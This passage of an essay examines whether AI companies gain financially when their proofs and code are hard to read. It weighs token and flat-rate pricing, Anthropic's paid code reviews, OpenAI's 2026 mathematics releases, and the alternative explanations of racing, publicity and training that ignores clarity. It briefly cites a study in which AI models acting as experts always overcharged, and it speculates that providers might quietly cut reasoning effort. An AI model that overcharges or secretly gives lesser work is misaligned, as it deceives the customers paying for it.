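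A flat rate creates a risk of undertreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention complaints that health maintenance organisations (American insurers that also organise their members' care) often provide cheap treatment to patients who need something more expensive. An AI provider with flat-rate subscribers could similarly cut back on reasoning or switch to a smaller model, and few subscribers could tell.

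A short answer isn't necessarily clear. To write clearly, a model may have to draft, gather scattered definitions and revise, all of which uses tokens. A provider that bills by the token is paid for revision as well as padding. One that charges a flat rate has a reason to save on both, so it might send an answer that is brief and cryptic.

A provider that charges per task gains by passing the agreed test as cheaply as it can. If the test is a Lean check, the provider gets paid even for a proof that nobody can follow. It has a reason to write clearly if a person has to understand the answer before paying.

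A provider that charges a single price per task also gains nothing by exaggerating how hard the task was. It can gain by exaggerating if it charges more for difficult tasks and decides which ones are difficult. In the simulated markets in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), AI models playing liable experts always overcharged unless the researchers gave them a preference for fair outcomes.

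OpenAI gave its 722 manuscripts away, so none of these plans explains why some of them were so hard to read. OpenAI could profit from that difficulty only if readers later paid for AI help in understanding them.

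## Do unreadable results create recurring demand for computing?

The recurring-demand argument holds that readers do end up paying for that help. Commentators on software have made parts of this argument. AI World describes a "full loop" in which Claude Code writes a company's code, bugs included, and Anthropic then charges the same company for an AI review that looks for them. Epsilla (2026), a software vendor, calls the charge a "Code Review Tax". These are complaints about bugs and prices, and it takes several more steps to get from there to a claim about readability. The full argument is a reconstruction from remarks like these, and it has five premises:

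1. Readers need AI to digest the output.
2. They pay for that use and wouldn't have bought it anyway.
3. They pay more than the extra computing costs the provider.
4. They buy from the provider that released the output, and not from a rival.
5. The output doesn't drive away customers who were worth more.

The provider's gain is roughly the product of the first four premises, minus whatever it loses through the fifth, so a few half-true premises are enough to make it small.

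### Do readers need AI to follow the output?

Some readers clearly do, as Moshkovitz did with the Unique Games proof. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) says he regularly asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics. But people ask questions about well-written papers too. The argument concerns only the extra AI use that bad writing causes, and nobody seems to have measured that.

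Digestion also takes the reader's own time, which limits how much she can use AI. *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* quotes Tao's description of digestion as "subjective and human-paced". Suppose a specialist spends a 40-hour week on a paper of 100,000 tokens and asks GPT-6.2 Astra five questions an hour. If each question sends the whole paper to the model again and gets a 2,000-token answer, it costs 88 cents at list prices, or $176 for the week. At $100 an hour, her time costs $4,000. Worse writing might double the number of questions, but it also makes her more likely to give up on the paper.

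Many readers may never try to understand hard results. *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* argues that people won't need to understand what AI discovers, and that nobody will be left to read explanations of mathematics at the frontier. *Even more on AI and math* makes the milder prediction that people will mostly trust proofs they don't understand because models are good at checking them. If either is right, readers won't pay to have hard results explained. The provider could still sell them checking, although a Lean check needs no AI model once the formal proof exists. *Even more on AI and math* also considers training more mathematicians to keep up, but most of that spending would go on salaries and little would reach AI companies.

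Clear papers might create more demand for computing than cryptic ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that build on it. A mathematician who understands a result and spends six months extending it with a model's help will probably use far more AI than one who questions a model for an evening and gives up, so a provider has a commercial reason to want people to understand its results. It isn't clear, though, how many of the mathematicians who wrote those five papers used AI.

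### How much could mathematicians bring in?

If the October release led 20,000 mathematicians to buy ChatGPT's $200 monthly plan for a year, they would pay OpenAI $48 million. That is two and a half times as many people as Braverman's count of academic research mathematicians in the United States. Mills (2026) writes in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which scales up a recent period's sales to a full year, is about $50 billion. The mathematicians would add about 0.1% to that, or 0.24% if they all chose the $500 plan instead.

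Even $48 million is a high estimate. It comes to $2,400 per mathematician, enough to buy the tokens for nearly 14 week-long readings like the one in the example above. Few people will spend 14 weeks of a year reading OpenAI's proofs, so most who pay for a whole year will also want the plan for their own research, and many of them would have bought it without the October release. The following calculation makes rough allowances for this and for the other premises.

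| Invented figures | Left over |
|---|---|
| 20,000 mathematicians pay $200 a month for a year | $48 million |
| Half would have subscribed anyway | $24 million |
| Half of the others choose a rival's plan | $12 million |
| Computing takes half of the revenue | $6 million |

For OpenAI, $6 million is very little money, equal to a little over an hour of the cash it expects to burn this year. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that the company expects to burn $45 billion over the year.

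Revenue from sales to readers looks larger next to the cost of the release itself. Leech and colleagues estimate that each attempt used $100 to $1,000 of computing, so the roughly 4,000 attempts would have used $400,000 to $4 million. The lower end seems plausible, since OpenAI put the cost of tokens for ten earlier results at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. On these numbers, sales to readers could just about pay for the computing. That might matter to a small team that had to justify its budget, but OpenAI's management seems unlikely to plan a release around it.

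OpenAI also gives away much of the access it would have to sell. Its programme for academic researchers gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. If all of them would otherwise have paid $200 a month, OpenAI loses $240 million a year in sales, five times the revenue in the first row of the table. The true loss is surely much smaller, because most of them would not have paid that much. But the programme serves the same people who are most likely to struggle through the October papers.

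The number of researchers limits what OpenAI could earn from them, even if free access creates a habit that OpenAI might later charge for. To get even 1% of its revenue from digestion, OpenAI would need more than 200,000 people to pay $200 a month for that purpose alone. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* makes the same point about OpenAI's mathematical work in general, noting that few markets are smaller or less lucrative than professional academic mathematics.

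### Does the extra use make money?

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. The adjustment leaves out some costs, and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives the quarter's operating loss as $13.5 billion. In 2025, OpenAI lost about $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026).

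These losses include spending on research and on training future models, which doesn't depend on how many questions customers ask. OpenAI could therefore lose billions overall and still profit from each extra token it sells.

Anthropic's accounts come closer to answering the question, because they show both its revenue and its spending on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) takes its figures from the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, or just over $2 of revenue for every dollar spent on computing. Two quarters earlier, it had collected less than 70 cents for every dollar. If an extra sale costs about as much to serve as the average one, extra use has recently become profitable for Anthropic.

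An extra sale may cost far less than the average one, though. Anthropic has signed contracts worth $630 billion for computing capacity and can't cancel about 70% of that, so it pays whether it uses the capacity or not. If its data centres had idle machines, answering another customer's questions would cost it little more than electricity, and it would keep most of what the customer paid. If they were full, it could answer those questions only by turning other customers away or slowing them down. The incentive to create extra demand is therefore weak while computing is scarce, but it would become much stronger if providers had more capacity than they could sell.

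Extra use within a flat-rate plan brings in no extra revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares AI plans with internet access in the 1990s. The online service AOL switched to unlimited use for $19.95 a month in December 1996, and its members' average time online rose from 7 hours a month to 23. When AOL later raised its price by two dollars, its chief executive, Steve Case, explained that "each additional minute our members spend online adds to our cost". Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In April 2026 it stopped letting customers run heavy third-party agents on its flat-rate plans, which it would have had no reason to do if heavy use of those plans made money.

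OpenAI might therefore lose money on the 20,000 mathematicians in the estimate if they spent all day asking a model to explain proofs. But Parekh also reports that Anthropic moved its top model from subscriptions to pay-as-you-go pricing in July. If providers charge for more use this way, they will earn more from customers who need help understanding earlier output.

### Code review, where the same company sells both products

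The argument is stronger for software than for mathematics because AI-written code has many more customers, their employers pay for it, and the companies that sell AI coding tools also sell AI reviewers.

In March 2026, Anthropic launched a product that examines pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic's *Code Review* describes how several AI agents read the change alongside the rest of the code, each looking for a different kind of problem. Another step then checks the suspected problems against what the code does, to remove false alarms. The agents post the remaining problems as comments on the relevant lines. They don't approve or block changes, so a person still decides. A review takes 20 minutes on average.

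Anthropic charges for this by the token, on top of the customer's subscription, and says that reviews average $15 to $25. The price depends on the size of the change, the complexity of the code and how many suspected problems the agents have to verify. At least for this service, the pricing explicitly links harder-to-check work to more revenue, as the recurring-demand argument requires. If Claude Code writes a longer, more convoluted change with more apparent faults, Anthropic earns more from reviewing it.

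AI World repeats an example of a team with 100 developers who each propose one change per working day, or about 2,000 a month. At $20 a review, reviewing each change once would cost the team $40,000 a month. Customers can also have the agents review a change again each time its author updates it, so a change updated three times would cost about $80 to review.

The company that He and colleagues studied, which doubled its output with AI, gives a more realistic idea of how much AI review adds to a customer's bill. In April 2026 it was spending $856 per developer on Claude Code, and AI reviewers looked at 84% of the changes. If it had bought those reviews from Anthropic at $20 each, they would have cost another $744 per developer, nearly as much as writing the code with AI.

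Anthropic has 11,900 customers that each pay it more than $100,000 a year. If one in eight of them spent as much on reviews as the team in AI World's example, they would pay Anthropic about $710 million a year in total. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, so this would be about 1% of its annual revenue at that pace, ten times the share that mathematicians could add for OpenAI.

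But only part of that money would come from poor legibility. Teams review clear code too, and they need more reviews mostly because they now have more code. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* reports that Anthropic gave this reason for the product, saying code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and made review the bottleneck. If clearer code would cut the average review from $20 to $15, unclear code would account for a quarter of the $710 million, or about 0.26% of Anthropic's revenue, before subtracting computing costs. Even if all 11,900 customers bought as many reviews as the team in the example, the share would be only about 2%.

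Messy code also leads to more AI use outside of reviews. An agent has to read the relevant parts of a program before changing it, and it may have to read them again for the next change. Suppose needless repetition doubles the existing code it reads each time from 200,000 tokens to 400,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the extra reading would add $1.60 to the cost of every change, or about 8% of the $19 per change that the company in He and colleagues' study spent on Claude Code. This is a small amount, but the customer would pay it for as long as agents worked on the program, and few customers would notice it in the total.

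Customers have some control over what they spend on reviews. They can set a monthly limit, request reviews only for particular changes, or have Claude Code review a change locally. They can also tell the reviewer to post at most five minor comments, or to stop raising new minor points after the first round. These options suggest that Anthropic isn't trying to sell as many reviews as possible, although companies with large budgets would probably have insisted on some of these controls anyway. Codacy sells a competing product, but its *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request* correctly points out that once a team reaches its spending limit, the remaining changes that month go without an AI review, and one of them may be the large, risky change that most needed it.

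Buying a review can also make sense. If a human reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, a $20 review pays for itself when it saves more than 12 minutes or occasionally catches an expensive bug. AI World reports that only 16% of Anthropic's own pull requests got substantive comments before the company used the tool internally, and 54% did afterward. A customer who gets the same benefit isn't a victim of the loop, though better code in the first place would have served that customer better.

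### Does the sale go to the company that caused the difficulty?

Customers can use one company's model to understand another's output. OpenAI's October papers are on a public website, and a mathematician can paste them into Claude or Gemini as easily as into ChatGPT. Idrissi usually gives a promising argument from a model to two or three other models and asks them what is wrong with it. If those models come from other companies, an unconvincing proof from one provider brings more business to its rivals than to that provider.

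In software, the shared blind spots that Catalini and colleagues warn about give buyers a reason to prefer a rival's reviewer. CodeAnt AI, which sells its own reviewer, calls this the "self-review problem" and thinks using several agents, as Anthropic does, only partly solves it. A cautious company that writes code with Claude Code might therefore buy reviews from another vendor.

It could also save money. CodeAnt AI charges a flat $24 per user each month for unlimited reviews, so the team of 100 developers would pay $2,400 a month instead of $40,000. CodeAnt AI's reviews may be less thorough, and because reviews are a credence good, a buyer would have trouble telling. But with a price gap that large, Anthropic can't count on its coding customers to pay whatever it asks for reviews.

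However, prices are not always easy to compare. GitHub, where many programmers store and share their code, sells AI reviews through credits worth one cent each. GitHub's business plan includes 1,900 credits ($19) and its enterprise plan 3,900 ($39), according to Codacy's *AI code review · billing model comparison*. Codacy says GitHub doesn't disclose which model does the reviewing, and that customers can't know what a single review will cost.

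Competition gives each provider less incentive to produce unreadable work than the industry has as a whole. Suppose a provider sells 40% of all AI use, and unreadable output from its models leads customers to spend an extra $10 on AI help. If they divide this spending according to market share, the provider gets $4 and its rivals get $6. After computing costs, it might keep $2. Customers who dislike the output blame that provider alone. A monopolist would keep the whole gain, and so would a group of providers who agreed to let their output get worse. A provider with competitors has much more to gain from producing work that is easier to read than theirs.

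A provider could keep more of the sales if only its own models could explain its output. The model behind the October results was not on sale when OpenAI published them, and if weaker models had been unable to make sense of the papers, OpenAI could later have sold access to the only one that could. But Astra, which was already on sale, answered Moshkovitz's questions, though nobody has established how accurately. Anthropic posted its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time as OpenAI, which suggests that at least one rival has models that can follow work at this level.

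If OpenAI sold explanations of the proofs, it would have one advantage that rivals couldn't easily copy. For all but ten of the results, it presumably has unpublished records of which ideas the model tried and why it abandoned them, and these could help a model explain the final proof. OpenAI would lose this advantage if it published the records.

Other readers pay nobody. Parekh argues that Google is now following AOL's example by offering "good enough" AI free or nearly free and making its money from advertising. Free products may not help much with the Unique Games proof, but they may be enough for someone who only needs the gist of a business report.

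Software can lock a company into using AI in general, which is more worrying than lock-in to one provider. If a company lets agents write most of its code for several years, its staff may gradually lose track of how the code works. The company could still switch easily from Claude to ChatGPT, but its own engineers couldn't take over until they had spent months relearning the system. This dependence benefits all providers, and it grows faster when the code is hard to read. Competition would still hold down prices, but the company would have to buy help from one of the providers.

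### Do customers leave?

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to years of spending on computing while its customers can leave at any time. A provider in that position takes a considerable risk if it annoys large customers to gain some extra reviews.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Forlini, attributed this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester said he "genuinely hated" certain aspects of the model and didn't recommend it over an Anthropic model for coding. Meanwhile, Google's new model was gaining market share. According to Landymore, insiders said existing customers had not increased their spending.

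If $50 billion is 20% below the target, the target was about $62.5 billion, and OpenAI is $12.5 billion a year short of it. That shortfall is about 260 times the $48 million that mathematicians might pay for help with its papers. If a reputation for bad writing cost OpenAI 0.1% of its existing sales, the loss would cancel out the entire $48 million.

This doesn't prove that customers leave because they can't read the output. The tester may have hated something else about GPT-6.2, and the model came out only in November, so it can't explain why revenue didn't grow in October. OpenAI had grown by almost 50% in the previous quarter, when, according to Dina, it benefited from new models, a push into agents and aggressive price cuts. Customers evidently respond to quality and price within months, so they probably also respond to how long the output takes them to read.

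They might respond less to poor legibility than to other faults, though, because the person who chooses an AI tool is often not the person who reviews its output. A manager who counts merged changes may never hear how long the reviews took. OpenAI's business customers didn't have to read the October papers, and most probably saw only headlines about hundreds of solved problems. Moshkovitz's complaints probably didn't lose OpenAI any corporate contracts, and the papers probably brought in very little money from people trying to understand them.

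### Benefiting without intending to

A provider can benefit from unreadable output even if nobody there wants it. Suppose an AI company tests two versions of a coding agent on its customers. One writes compact code, and the other writes longer code that leads to more follow-up requests. If the company judges the versions by how much customers use them, it will pick the second, and the employees who made the choice may sincerely believe that customers used it more because they liked it. The recurring-demand argument requires only this kind of unintended drift, which is much more plausible than a deliberate scheme.

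An even weaker version is still easier to believe. Companies are slower to fix problems that cost them little than problems that lose them sales. If a provider doesn't track the time people spend reading, its staff may never get around to improving the writing.

OpenAI's statements and actions suggest that it is not deliberately trying to profit from confusion. It has promised better exposition in future papers, which would reduce readers' need for AI help. It also gives free access to many of the people who might otherwise have paid for that help. In its earlier release of ten results, it said it hoped mathematicians would "engage deeply" with them and put them in context. The free access is better evidence than these statements, which are easy to make, and a company that did want to profit from confusion would be unlikely to say so.

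Anthropic has another reason to want readable code, because its own engineers have to work with what Claude writes. When Code Review examines one of Anthropic's own pull requests, Anthropic doesn't receive the $15 to $25 fee. It uses computing it could have sold, and its engineers spend time on the comments. If Claude wrote clearer code, Anthropic would save money internally, even if customers spent less on reviews.

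Showing intent would take something like an internal memo in which a provider rejected a clearer version of a model because customers would use it less. Nobody seems to have published one. Outsiders would need much less evidence to show that a provider benefits. OpenAI or Anthropic, for example, could give some existing customers a version that writes more clearly, leave the others with the old one, and compare what the two groups spend over the next six months, including on reviews and follow-up questions.

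## What else could explain why labs release work that is hard to read?

An AI company might publish hard-to-read proofs because it wants to be first, or because it cares more about publicity than clarity. Its models may write badly because their training rewarded correctness but not clarity. Some mathematicians would also rather have a rough proof now than a polished one next year. In all these cases, the company could release hard-to-read work without planning to sell help in understanding it.

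### The race to solve Navier–Stokes

In August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI models to prove that, under the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, a smooth outside force can make part of a fluid reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". The proof passed a Lean check by 22 August, and the two planned to keep working on a more elegant write-up.

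On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company responded by setting groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier problems. When nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. Its staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the groups' most useful insights and gave them to the agents in new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and the Lean check took another 17 hours.

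By then Buckmaster and Alpöge had learned that OpenAI had heard of their progress, and they felt they had to publish early. They announced their results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own 12 hours later. Buckmaster apologised for one of the pair's three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". They had 16 days after their Lean check to make it readable, while OpenAI had about two days to make a proof of more than 100 pages readable.

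Buckmaster is a professor and doesn't sell access to AI models, so he had no commercial reason to confuse anyone. He wanted to publish a readable paper, but a rumour was enough to make him release one he felt he had to apologise for. This is good evidence that a race to publish can produce unreadable papers even without a sales motive.

The two sides disagree about what happened in between. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* sets out both accounts, which have not been independently tested. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" and made a remark about his career that he took as a threat. Bubeck apologised for the remark but denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from his own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author,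 and that he thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author too.

Buckmaster also says that he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. Buckmaster has not claimed to know whether OpenAI used their data.

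The proposed rewrite would have made Buckmaster responsible for explaining OpenAI's proof. theHigherGeometer (2026) objected on Mastodon that this left him all the work of digesting the proof, when OpenAI's employees should have done it. Bubeck's account suggests that they couldn't have done it well because nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, which OpenAI needed to explain the proof but not to find it.

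theHigherGeometer called the work "monumental and thankless". "Thankless" may be too strong, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company offered to suggest that the pair should receive the prize. But the credit would have been for a discovery that Buckmaster hadn't made. A month earlier, OpenAI had itself written that claiming human authorship of an entirely AI-generated proof would misrepresent the system's contribution, so the paper would have had to be explicit about where the proof came from. Buckmaster declined.

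### Credit for the first proof

Buckmaster had reason to worry about being second. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, published in April 2026, David Bessis argued that whoever makes a proof understandable gets almost no credit, a stronger claim than Cohn later made. Bessis, a former research mathematician who left to found a machine-learning company, begins with his own mistake. He announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote down the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would write it up, but once he had claimed the result, nobody else had a reason to.

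He argues that rewarding theorems worked well enough for most of history because people could rarely solve a hard problem without first inventing concepts that made it easier to think about. A solution therefore showed that its author had found a useful new idea. It no longer shows this if AI can prove the theorem without producing an idea that people can use.

Bessis's main example is the sphere-packing problem, which asks how tightly equal balls can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it in dimension 8 and, with others, in dimension 24. Volunteers in the Lean community had been translating this work into Lean for several years when the company Math Inc. joined in, used some of their insights, went quiet, and then announced a complete AI-generated version of about 200,000 lines. (These are the AI-written sphere-packing proofs that scored worst for repetition in Aryal's study.)

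The volunteers could in principle have turned the 200,000 lines into something useful. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician, uses the word "canonization" for rewriting a one-off formal proof so that its definitions and lemmas are general enough for a shared library. He says this work is extremely difficult and slow. But Math Inc. had already taken the credit for the first formalization of a theorem of this importance, and Bessis says there was no social reward left for doing the cleanup. Patrick Massot, an expert in formal mathematics, advised young people to choose "less shiny projects" that AI companies were less likely to destroy.

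People clean up results more often than Bessis claims. Another of his papers left out hundreds of pages of necessary preliminaries, and other mathematicians later supplied many of them in a 700-page book. Researchers also simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, but by then OpenAI and Anthropic had taken the credit for it. People clean up a result when they need it for their own work, but few of the 372 October results are likely to attract that much interest.

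His predictions have held up better. He imagined an AI company spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis within a year and producing a Lean proof of 2 million lines, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. Seven months later, Anthropic's proof of the generalized version was nearly nine times as long.

### Headlines and investors

OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the $1 million prize for Navier–Stokes. Its executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is plausible, since the agents that solved it wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would cost $5.2 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price. OpenAI evidently wanted something other than the prize, and it said its goal was to report on its models' progress.

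Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, says in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that the main AI companies are in "a competition to the death" and are using mathematics to attract investors. An investor can understand that a company solved a famous problem without reading the solution. TNW's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* points out that OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes result on its press call before it had published the proof, so a more clearly written proof would not have changed the first day's headlines.

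Companies have less cynical reasons to work on mathematics. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning, says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies see the precision of mathematics as part of the key to general intelligence. A company pursuing general intelligence might learn all it needs from whether a proof is correct, and have little interest in how well it reads.

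OpenAI's release of ten results in August 2026 shows publicity and scholarship conflicting. An early version of its Astra model found the proofs and helped people prepare the manuscripts. The model then wrote Lean proofs, and OpenAI published the model's narration of its thinking for each result. OpenAI first announced that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting proofs used recent ideas from other people's work, and that OpenAI later corrected the announcement.

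Francesco Fournier-Facio, one of the critics, works on the same kind of mathematics as one of those proofs. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper itself, and blamed "the big PR machine" for the exaggeration. Stephen Miller criticized the other proof more harshly, saying it presented an argument from his 2016 paper as original. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

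Publicity can also give a company a reason to write clearly. When OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, signed a companion paper that presented the proof in human-readable form. stephenvantran (2026), a blogger, argues that their names did more for the announcement than any benchmark score could have, because a claim about AI and Erdős problems had been discredited the previous October. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* reports an explanation from Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, that people had missed the answer because most of those who worked on the conjecture believed, as Erdős did, that it was true, and so tried to prove it.

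A company with a Lean proof can show that a result is correct without recruiting nine mathematicians to understand it, so it needs expert endorsements much less. Better checking may therefore unintentionally give companies less reason to pay people to understand and explain the proofs.

### What training rewards

Companies often train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program scores the model's many attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. Suppose a model solves 50 problems out of 100 when it writes tersely and 48 when it explains each idea. If the score counts only correct answers, training will push the model toward the terse style. If both styles solved 50, training wouldn't push it toward either, and the model would keep its existing habits.

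Scoring clarity is harder than scoring correctness because it usually takes a knowledgeable reader. Even correctness is difficult to score when a proof is in ordinary language. Epoch AI, which runs mathematical benchmarks, calls checking such proofs "extremely labor intensive". In February 2026, OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research questions, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish without expert review whether the answers were correct. Researchers have experimented with training models to be legible as well as correct, but AI companies don't publish enough about their training to show how much weight they give to clarity.

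The papers suggest that it gets little. Henry Yuen spent years on one of the problems in the August release, which concerns how quickly the chance of winning a certain kind of quantum game shrinks when the players have to win many copies at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes at length, Yuen complained that the paper dwelt on routine setup and then introduced its crucial step in Section 4 as if it were obvious. He said that when a person writes like that, he suspects they are hiding something.

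Another mathematician, Elliot Glazer, offered a more innocent explanation, according to Mowshowitz. Glazer said the greatest weakness of OpenAI's models was that they couldn't identify the hard parts of a proof when explaining it to people. Without that ability, a model can't slow down where readers will struggle. Daniel Litt noticed something similar in the First Proof answers from several companies. He wrote that human authors often invented new objects and terms to capture what they were doing, while models "usually just plow ahead".

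Training explains why a model's first draft is bad, but not why a company publishes it. People prepared the August manuscripts and could have moved the crucial step to the front. OpenAI also sent Yuen a write-up a couple of days before the release, but he was too busy to look at it. With two more weeks, he might have told OpenAI what was wrong with the paper before everyone else read it.

### Would mathematicians rather wait?

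Mathematicians who care most about solving problems might reasonably want to know an answer at once, however badly written the proof. In a September declaration, 25 Fields medallists warned that the mass production of true-or-false answers could harm mathematics, and more than 7,000 people signed it within a week. The declaration describes solving problems as a means to understanding. Gowers, who helped explain the May result, refused to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) replies that mathematicians lie on a spectrum. For some, understanding is the goal, and for others it is mainly a way to solve more problems.

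Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this isn't necessarily a flaw. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took several decades and fills thousands of pages, and that no individual can fully absorb. But the people who wrote that proof also helped interpret it, and could answer questions about their parts. Nguyen's employer sells AI models too, and would benefit if mathematicians accepted the job of interpreting AI output.

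If a company withholds a solution for a year while it improves the writing, a doctoral student may spend that year on a problem that no longer needs solving. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted before its October release has called for early release. However, the student's year wouldn't be a complete waste. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

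It is also unclear how long better writing would delay release. If a specialist needed one week to rewrite each of the 372 October results, 50 specialists could finish in about seven and a half weeks. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $1.5 million, less than a third of the list price of the tokens used to solve Navier–Stokes. If each result took five weeks, the same team would cost $7.4 million and need nearly nine months. Many mathematicians might object to a wait that long, though few would object to two months.

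OpenAI could also have avoided the choice by publishing the theorems and Lean proofs immediately and the papers when they were ready. Mathematicians would have known which problems to stop working on, and those who couldn't wait could have asked for the drafts.

### Which explanation fits best?

Labs might release work that is hard to read simply because they are rushed or inattentive. If so, their work should be rough when they are racing competitors and improve when they have more time. If they wanted to profit from confusion, they would have good reason to charge for explanations and none to make their papers clearer.

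| | Profiting from confusion | Haste or neglect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who don't sell AI | Write clearly | Write badly in a race | Buckmaster apologised for "slop" |
| Company papers without a deadline | Stay unclear | Become clearer | Good in May, mixed in August, often poor in October |
| Help for readers | Costs extra | Is free or missing | Free ChatGPT for many researchers, paid code reviews from Anthropic |
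| Everyday answers | Are unclear | Are unclear if training ignores clarity | Yuen found ChatGPT's explanations frustrating |

Haste is a much better explanation than profit for both Buckmaster's paper and First Proof, which gave companies a week to answer its questions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the effort a "chaotic sprint", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

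Haste explains the October release less well. No one is known to have been racing OpenAI on most of the 372 problems, and OpenAI could have spent longer on the papers. It may still have felt rushed. After the August release, Alpöge gave Anthropic's Claude Fable the same ten problems without internet access and reported that it solved five within a day. If a rival can do that, another lab might be only days from matching any result OpenAI hasn't published.

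The number of results probably matters more. OpenAI had nine mathematicians to explain one result in May. At that ratio, its October results would have needed 3,348 mathematicians, more than 40% of all academic research mathematicians in the United States. Every August result came with a narration of the model's thinking, but only ten October results did, and Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published its prompts for only those ten. The number of proofs OpenAI could generate grew much faster than the number of people it had to explain them. Similarly, at the company that He and colleagues studied, the amount of code grew faster than reviewers could handle.

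Unclear everyday answers don't help much in choosing between the explanations, because poor training and a wish to sell more tokens would both produce them. But a company that hoped to charge for explaining its results would need a model that explains them well. Yuen spent about an hour asking ChatGPT why the proof's approach made sense, and got a frustrating mixture of jargon from three fields. That looks more like a model that explains badly than a plan to charge for explanations.

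The cost of rewriting is a poor excuse for the October papers being hard to read, whichever explanation is right. Yuen wished that OpenAI had spent "a couple more prompts" on improving the writing in August. At the cost Leech and colleagues estimate, OpenAI could have used as much computing to rewrite all 372 results as it had used to find them, for no more than $372,000. But if Glazer is right about the models' weakness, more prompts might have produced longer papers with the crucial step still buried in Section 4.

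## Would clearer output serve users better, and what would it cost?

Rewriting a paper is worth the cost only if enough people read it. Suppose tidying costs E, and each of n readers then saves h hours worth w dollars an hour. Tidying pays when:

**E < n × h × w**

| Invented figures | |
|---|---|
| Cost of tidying (E) | $500 |
| Readers (n) | 50 |
| Hours saved per reader (h) | 5 |
| Value of a reader's hour (w) | $60 |
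| Total saving (n × h × w) | $15,000 |

In this example, tidying saves thirty times what it costs. It would still be worth doing with only two readers, or with 50 readers who each saved a little more than ten minutes. If a specialist spent a week on the work instead, at a cost of $4,000, it would need 14 readers to break even, and some of the 372 October results may never have that many.

OpenAI couldn't have known which papers people would read. Tidying all 372 at $500 each would have cost $186,000, which the savings from 620 readings would cover, an average of fewer than two per paper. OpenAI could instead have tidied a paper only after several people asked about it. But the first readers, who are often the experts everyone else relies on, would then have had no help.

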